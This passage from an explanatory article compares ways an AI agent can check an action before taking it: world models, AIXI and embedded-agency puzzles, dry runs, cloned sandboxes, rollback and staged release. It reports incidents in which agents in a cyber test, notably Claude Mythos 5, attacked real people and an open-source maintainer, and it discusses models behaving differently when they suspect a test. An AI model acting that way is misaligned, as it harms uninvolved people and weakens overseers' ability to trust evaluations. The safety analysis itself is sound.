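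Critics focus on that gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model and not to the world. He doubts that anyone can build a detailed enough model of most serious threats from AI, or measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. Supporters can answer that engineers already certify aircraft and bridges using imperfect models plus a safety margin, and that an explicit model at least lets others find its mistakes. This is a good argument for bridges, whose materials engineers have long tested, but a weaker one for an agent that acts among people who respond to what it does.

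Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI program, which started under Dalrymple. In 2026 it is still a research program, and no leading developer offers such a certificate for a general-purpose agent. AI systems have become far better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, which makes the verifier more realistic. The world model and the specification remain the hard parts, because checking a proof doesn't show whether either describes the real server.

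*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also explores a version that needs no single correct model. Its guardrail evaluates an action under many theories of the world and bounds the risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. The bound holds only if the true theory is among those included.

### Planning over every possible world

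In theory, an agent could meet that condition by considering every theory that a computer can run. Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. Let eᵢ stand for the observation and reward at step i, rᵢ for the reward alone, and m for the last step. AIXI chooses

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, and q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with one particular future. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the formula is ordinary planning. AIXI adds up the rewards in each future, averages over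 what it might observe and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step.

This limits how often the agent can predict badly. Suppose the world is a deterministic program 10,000 bits long. That program has a weight of at least 2^(−10,000) and always fits the observations. Each time the weighted mixture gives what actually happens a probability of 50% or less, the combined weight of the programs that still fit falls by at least half. The combined weight can't fall below the true program's weight, so this can happen at most 10,000 times, however long the agent runs.

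The guarantee covers only the actions that AIXI takes. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen U can give a large weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed behavior leads to permanently low reward. AIXI would then stick to that behavior and never find out that the belief was false.

AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can determine in general which programs will ever produce a given output. Planners approximate it by considering fewer worlds and fewer futures.

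### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that a real agent can't hold a complete and detailed model of its world, because it is part of that world and smaller than it. AIXI doesn't have this limit because it stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game, and is larger than anything in it.

The agent with the full disk may well run on the server it is cleaning. Its notes take up space on the disk, its simulations slow down other jobs, and `backup-old` might contain a file the agent needs. A complete model of the server would have to include the agent and its model of the server, which would have to include the agent again, and so on. The agent has to leave things out, so none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.

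Bayesian reasoning loses its guarantees in that case, because the true program has a weight of zero and the limit on mistakes in the argument above no longer holds. Suppose a job reads the directory once a month, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that a job reads it every night or that nothing ever does. After one quiet night, the agent rules out the nightly job and becomes certain that the directory is unused. When the monthly job runs on the 30th night, both hypotheses have a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule requires the agent to divide by zero. If the hypotheses allow for some noise, the agent instead settles on whichever is least wrong and can become very confident in it.

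One theoretical reply is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed. A hypothesis may describe only some aspects of the world, such as the scheduler, and the agent plans for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. An agent that knows nothing about other users of the directory would be very cautious under this rule, much like the worst-case agents described earlier. The everyday approach is to keep some probability for "none of the above", which avoids the division by zero but doesn't tell the agent what to expect.

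### Simulating an action the agent won't take

To compare two actions, an agent has to imagine taking the one it will reject. This becomes difficult if the agent can predict its own behavior. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

An agent that uses conditional probabilities fails as soon as it is certain of its choice. For example, if it is certain that it won't take $10, it can't calculate the expected value of taking it, because that would require dividing by zero.

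A more surprising failure affects an agent that reasons by proof. Suppose it knows its own program and searches for proofs of what each action would earn. Let P be the sentence "taking the $5 earns $5, and taking the $10 earns $0." If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. The agent then takes the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
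2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent didn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own logic can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

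Every step in the reasoning is valid, and more thinking doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the sentence true. *Embedded Agency* calls the result a spurious counterfactual. An agent that wrongly expects an action to go badly avoids it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Several proposals solve part of the problem. The agent could look for the shortest proofs first, which works here because the proof that $10 is more than $5 is very short, but in a more complicated world the spurious proof can be shorter. The agent could also be somewhat uncertain about what it will do, which avoids the division by zero but can produce strange expectations. In one of the survey's examples, an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore associates the right path with being broken, and keeps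 going left for that reason alone.

Another reply is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what actually happens. This is reasonable when the choice is between $5 and $10 bills, but not when an action would delete the only copy of live data. Logicians have also proposed that the agent first search for a proof that it won't take a certain action, and immediately take that action if it finds one. A consistent system then can't contain such a proof, which blocks the spurious reasoning. But this fully protects the agent only if it can search all possible proofs.

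Ordinary planners don't face this problem because they treat the action as an external input. WebDreamer's world model receives "click on Electronics" and predicts the next page, whether or not the agent would choose to click there. No current LLM agent chooses actions by searching for proofs about its own code.

A related error does affect LLMs, though. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained in 2021 that a model trained to continue recorded behavior may treat an action as evidence about the situation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old directories are in use, and administrators check them all and delete only the other 950. A model trained on their records, in which no deletion does harm, may predict that deleting `backup-old` is harmless. But if an agent deletes it without checking, the risk of harm is 5%. To avoid this error, the model would have to learn from actions that somebody chose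 regardless of the circumstances, or from records that include what the administrators checked first.

Treating the action as an outside input also fails when other parts of the world make the same decision. Suppose two servers hold the only two copies of some data, and a separate instance of the same agent manages each server. Both disks fill up on the same night. Each agent confirms that the other server has a copy, simulates the deletion with the other server unchanged, and correctly concludes that the data would survive. Both agents then delete their copies, and the data is lost. An agent that realized the other was reasoning the same way would predict this, but it would then have to simulate a decision it is still making. Engineers have a simpler solution, a lock that only one agent can hold at a time.

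## Comparison with trying the action in a sandbox

An agent that works on a file server can sometimes copy the server, delete `backup-old` in the copy and watch what breaks, instead of predicting it. This can reveal problems that a rollout would miss, because a rollout starts from what the agent believes about the server. For example, if a job reads the directory through a link that the agent never noticed, the rollout will leave the job out, but in the copy the job will run and fail.

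People use the word "sandbox" loosely, for any of three methods:

- Predicting the outcome. A world model describes what the command would do, and nothing runs.
- Executing in a copy. The command really runs, but on a clone that the agent can throw away.
- Executing for real with a way back. The command changes the live server, and the agent keeps whatever it needs to undo the change.

### Emulated tools

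Some test environments called sandboxes only predict what an action would do. An early one is ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. The agent under test could call tools such as a bank account or a terminal, and GPT-4 wrote what each tool would have returned. This let the team test agents on 36 sets of tools without building or connecting any of them. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could have happened with real tools.

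Testers still put agents in simulated scenarios. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests in Petri, a tool that uses LLMs to simulate the entire scenario around an agent. Qwen-AgentWorld is a model trained for a similar purpose.

Emulation can include things that nobody can copy into a sandbox, such as a colleague who answers an email. However, an emulated server contains only the jobs that the prompt describes or the LLM makes up, so it can't reveal an unknown job that reads `backup-old`.

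### Dry runs

Some programs, such as the file-copying program rsync, have a dry-run option that lists what they would change without making the changes. The real program reads the real files, so the list doesn't depend on what the agent believes about them.

The usual Unix delete command has no dry run, but the agent can list everything under the path first. That check might well have saved the developer's profile that Claude Opus 5 deleted, because a live user folder looks different from a backup. But the listing has to treat links the same way the delete command does, because in the case of the 48,218 files, a listing that stopped at the junctions would have looked harmless.

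A dry run covers only the program's own changes. It can show that a deletion would remove the right 40 GB of files, but not that a nightly report would fail without them.

### Cloned environments

The obvious way to clone a server is to copy every file. At 500 MB per second, copying `backup-old` alone would take 80 seconds and need 40 GB of free space, which the full disk doesn't have. A search that tries many actions would need a fresh copy for each one.

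Copy-on-write avoids most of this work. The clone shares all its files with the original, and the system stores only what changes afterwards. Dong (2026), in *DeltaBox*, applies the idea to agents. Existing methods duplicate the whole state of a sandbox, which takes between hundreds of milliseconds and seconds each time the agent saves or restores it. DeltaBox reduces this to milliseconds in two ways:

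1. For files, it freezes the layer that the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. New changes go into the new layer, and the system goes back by switching layers.
2. For running programs, it keeps a frozen template of the process and starts a new copy from that template.

A coordinator pairs the two, so that files and memory always come from the same moment.

Suppose a search saves and restores its sandbox 100 times. If each of the 200 operations takes half a second, the agent waits 100 seconds. If each takes five milliseconds, the total wait is one second. An LLM usually needs longer than a few milliseconds to write even a short prediction, so for quick commands on local files, running the command in a sandbox can be faster than predicting the result.

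Some tools are harder to restart. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) deals with long interactive sessions, such as those in chip design software. If the agent has to save its work to files and relaunch the tool every time it backtracks, it either explores fewer alternatives or uses a lot of time and memory. The system instead forks the running session. *Planarian* (2026) lets an agent save, restore and fork both local and remote state, and reports that agents did better work because they could explore alternatives.

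In the WebDreamer experiments on VisualWebArena, a tree search that tried actions for real succeeded slightly more often than WebDreamer, which predicted their results, but took about four times as long. Faster forking would narrow the gap in time. However, the search was possible only because VisualWebArena runs on its own copies of websites, and an agent can't fork a website that someone else runs.

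A perfect copy also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Qian and colleagues gave agents an exact clone of the current environment as a simulator, and most of the agents used it badly. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents still broke rules after seeing sandbox results.

### What a clone of the server would reveal

If the agent deletes `backup-old` in a clone in the afternoon and checks for errors an hour later, it will find none, because the nightly report hasn't run yet. The agent can leave the clone running until morning, move its clock forward, or start every scheduled job by hand. The last option is fastest and also covers jobs that run only once a month.

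Some jobs will fail in the clone for unrelated reasons, for instance because they can't reach a database outside it. The agent should therefore run the same jobs in two clones, one with the directory and one without. Only a job that fails without the directory and succeeds with it is evidence against the deletion.

This test will show the actual error message, which a world model would have to predict. It won't show that a program on another server reads the files over the network, or that a colleague needs them in March. It also won't show that the directory is the only copy of live data, because nothing in the clone fails when unique data disappears. The agent should look for a second copy first, because until it has confirmed one, learning about the nightly job can't change its choice.

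The live server also keeps changing while the clone runs. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody starts a job that needs the directory, an overnight test is still reliable enough in the morning. But a clone that waits for the monthly job will be out of date by the time the job runs. Before acting, the agent should compare the live server's schedule with the clone's and repeat the test if they differ.

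### Snapshots and rollback

Agents can also act on the live system and undo the action if something fails. Databases have long supported this through transactions. An agent can delete records, see whether the database reports an error, and roll back the transaction before other users see any change.

If the agent deletes `backup-old` to free space on a full disk, a snapshot on the same disk prevents almost all of that space from being freed, because it has to keep the files to be able to restore them. To free the space, the agent has to keep the snapshot on another disk, which amounts to quarantine, or delete the snapshot, which then becomes the irreversible step.

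Restoring too much also does damage. If the agent returns the whole server to yesterday's snapshot because the nightly report failed, it erases everything colleagues have saved since then. It should restore only the directory.

The agent's memory creates another difficulty. If the system restores the files but not the agent's notes, the notes still describe the directory as gone. If it restores the notes too, the agent loses its record of why the attempt failed and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both but keeps a separate record of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent gives a concrete reason when it requests a rollback, and returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

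Returning an agent to a recent state can save much of the work of starting over. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways to recover when a tool fails. After late failures, restoring the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn let the agent complete 27 or 29 of 30 goals, depending on the version. The version that completed 27 used 20% less energy per completed goal than a comparable restart (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). After early failures, when a restart discards little work, the difference was only 3% and could be due to chance.

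Effects outside the system are harder to reverse. *Atomix* (2026) treats an agent's tool calls as transactions. It repeats failed calls, avoids carrying out the same request twice, and runs a compensating action when a change outside the system can still be reversed. In a test on 30 simulated retail tasks with a fault probability of 30%, Atomix completed 57% without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7% by the same standard.

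Its advantage was largest when a call took effect but the agent never received the reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies the same problem and finds that agents that retry often repeat an action that has already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system first reduced the duplicates. If the connection drops just after an agent deletes `backup-old`, and a colleague then creates a new directory with that name, an agent that retries without checking will delete the new directory.

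This protection adds moderate overhead in the available measurements. In *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system, transaction control took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding time spent waiting for approval. Token use fell by 24% to 28% in some modes, mainly because the system stopped unsafe runs that an ordinary agent would have continued. In separate recovery tests, rollback took only 2.9% of the time, and most of the rest was spent running the step that failed and checking that the task could continue.

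These tests mostly concern tool failures, which usually give some sign. But an agent that has deleted the wrong directory gets no error, so it has no reason to ask for a rollback until the report fails. *UndoBench* (2026) accordingly measures recovery separately from task performance. When a sandbox can't contain an action's effects, the safest rule is not to try the action there. *AOSpec* (2026) follows this rule when it runs predicted actions ahead of time in a sandbox to speed up agents.

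### Staged release

In a staged release, an operator applies a change to a small part of a system and watches for problems before extending the change. Software companies introduce new versions this way. An agent with 200 similar servers could clean up one and wait overnight before touching the others.

With a single directory, the agent can stage the change over time. It renames `backup-old` for one night, moves it to quarantine for a week, and then deletes it. Anybody who needs the files will notice while the agent can still restore them. Like any live action, this shows how real jobs and colleagues are affected, but it can also do real harm, since the nightly report may fail once.

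Moving some of the files first is less reliable. Suppose the directory holds 1,000 files and the agent moves 100 at random. If a job reads 50 of the files, there is a more than 99% chance that the agent moves at least one of them. If the job reads only one file, the chance is 10%.

| | Fidelity | Coverage | Speed and cost | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout or emulated tools | As good as the model and the agent's beliefs | Anything the model can describe, including people | Usually seconds and LLM calls | None |
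| Dry run | Exact for the program's own changes | Nothing that happens afterwards | Usually seconds | None, if the option works as documented |
| Clone | Real commands and real errors, as of the time of copying | Only what somebody copied, for as long as it runs | Milliseconds to create at best, hours to wait for a nightly job | None, if the isolation is complete |
| Live action with rollback | Real | The whole live system, until the agent gives up the way back | Storage, plus checks after each step | Real, and only partly reversible |
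| Staged release | Real | Whatever happens during each stage | Days or weeks | Real, but smaller at first |

An email is hard to test. In a cloned environment with a fake mailbox, the agent can confirm that the attachment is the right one, but not how the recipient will react. It can use a world model to guess the reaction. Sending the message to one person before sending it to 500 gives real evidence of how people react, but the agent can't take back that first message.

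### A sandbox with an open connection

A sandbox prevents harm only if the effects of the agent's actions stay inside it. In July 2026, AISI was testing several models' hacking skills in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, internet access was deliberately enabled so that the agents could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

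AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, as intended, but the sandbox had never isolated them from the rest of the world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the setup the same way and reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

A sandbox can also be connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live.

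Telling an agent which systems are real may not stop it from attacking them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July case with simulated tool replies and no internet. To the agent's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every observed run with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. They suspect motivated reasoning, because the model's poor arguments always favored the conclusion that let it continue the task.

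AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A clone of the file server needs similar safeguards, even with a well-behaved agent, because it contains the original's passwords and the addresses of live systems. Starting the nightly report there could send real emails or write to a real database. The agent's operator should block outgoing connections, replace the passwords, and give the agent separate credentials for the clone and the live server, so that a command meant for the clone can't run on the live server by mistake.

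### Models that suspect a test

Sandbox results can also mislead if the model recognizes the sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude models in almost none. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the better behavior came from this suspicion, so the improvement may still be genuine.

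This bias may make a model behave better than it would in real use if it infers that its conduct is being judged, or worse if it infers that nothing around it is real and so no one can be harmed. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic has acknowledged this problem for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the model's system card that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. These figures come from reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic says test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.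 Without one, readers can't correct the test results for it.

This limit applies only to tests of an agent's choices, because a delete command does the same thing to the same files whatever the model suspects. An agent that explores freely in a clone and then starts afresh on the live server may choose differently the second time. If it instead writes a script, runs it in the clone and then runs it unchanged on the live server, its suspicions can't change the steps between the two runs.

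### Combining the methods

The methods work well in sequence because they miss different things. Rollouts are based on the agent's beliefs, including false ones, but can cover people and distant consequences. Testing on a clone corrects many of the false beliefs but leaves out other servers and their users. A reversible step on the live server includes both, but only while the agent can still undo it.

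The agent with the full disk might imagine ten ways to free space and drop those that free too little or clearly endanger live data. It could then test all the remaining candidates in copies if cloning takes milliseconds. If each test takes an hour, it should test only the two or three best candidates and the assumptions that would change its choice.

If deleting `backup-old` is still the best option after the scheduled jobs have run in both clones, the agent confirms that a second copy exists and renames the directory for a night. It then moves the files to the second disk for a week, or longer if a monthly job might need them. Only the final deletion cannot be undone, so just before deleting the files, the agent searches the scheduler again and checks that it can still read the other copy.
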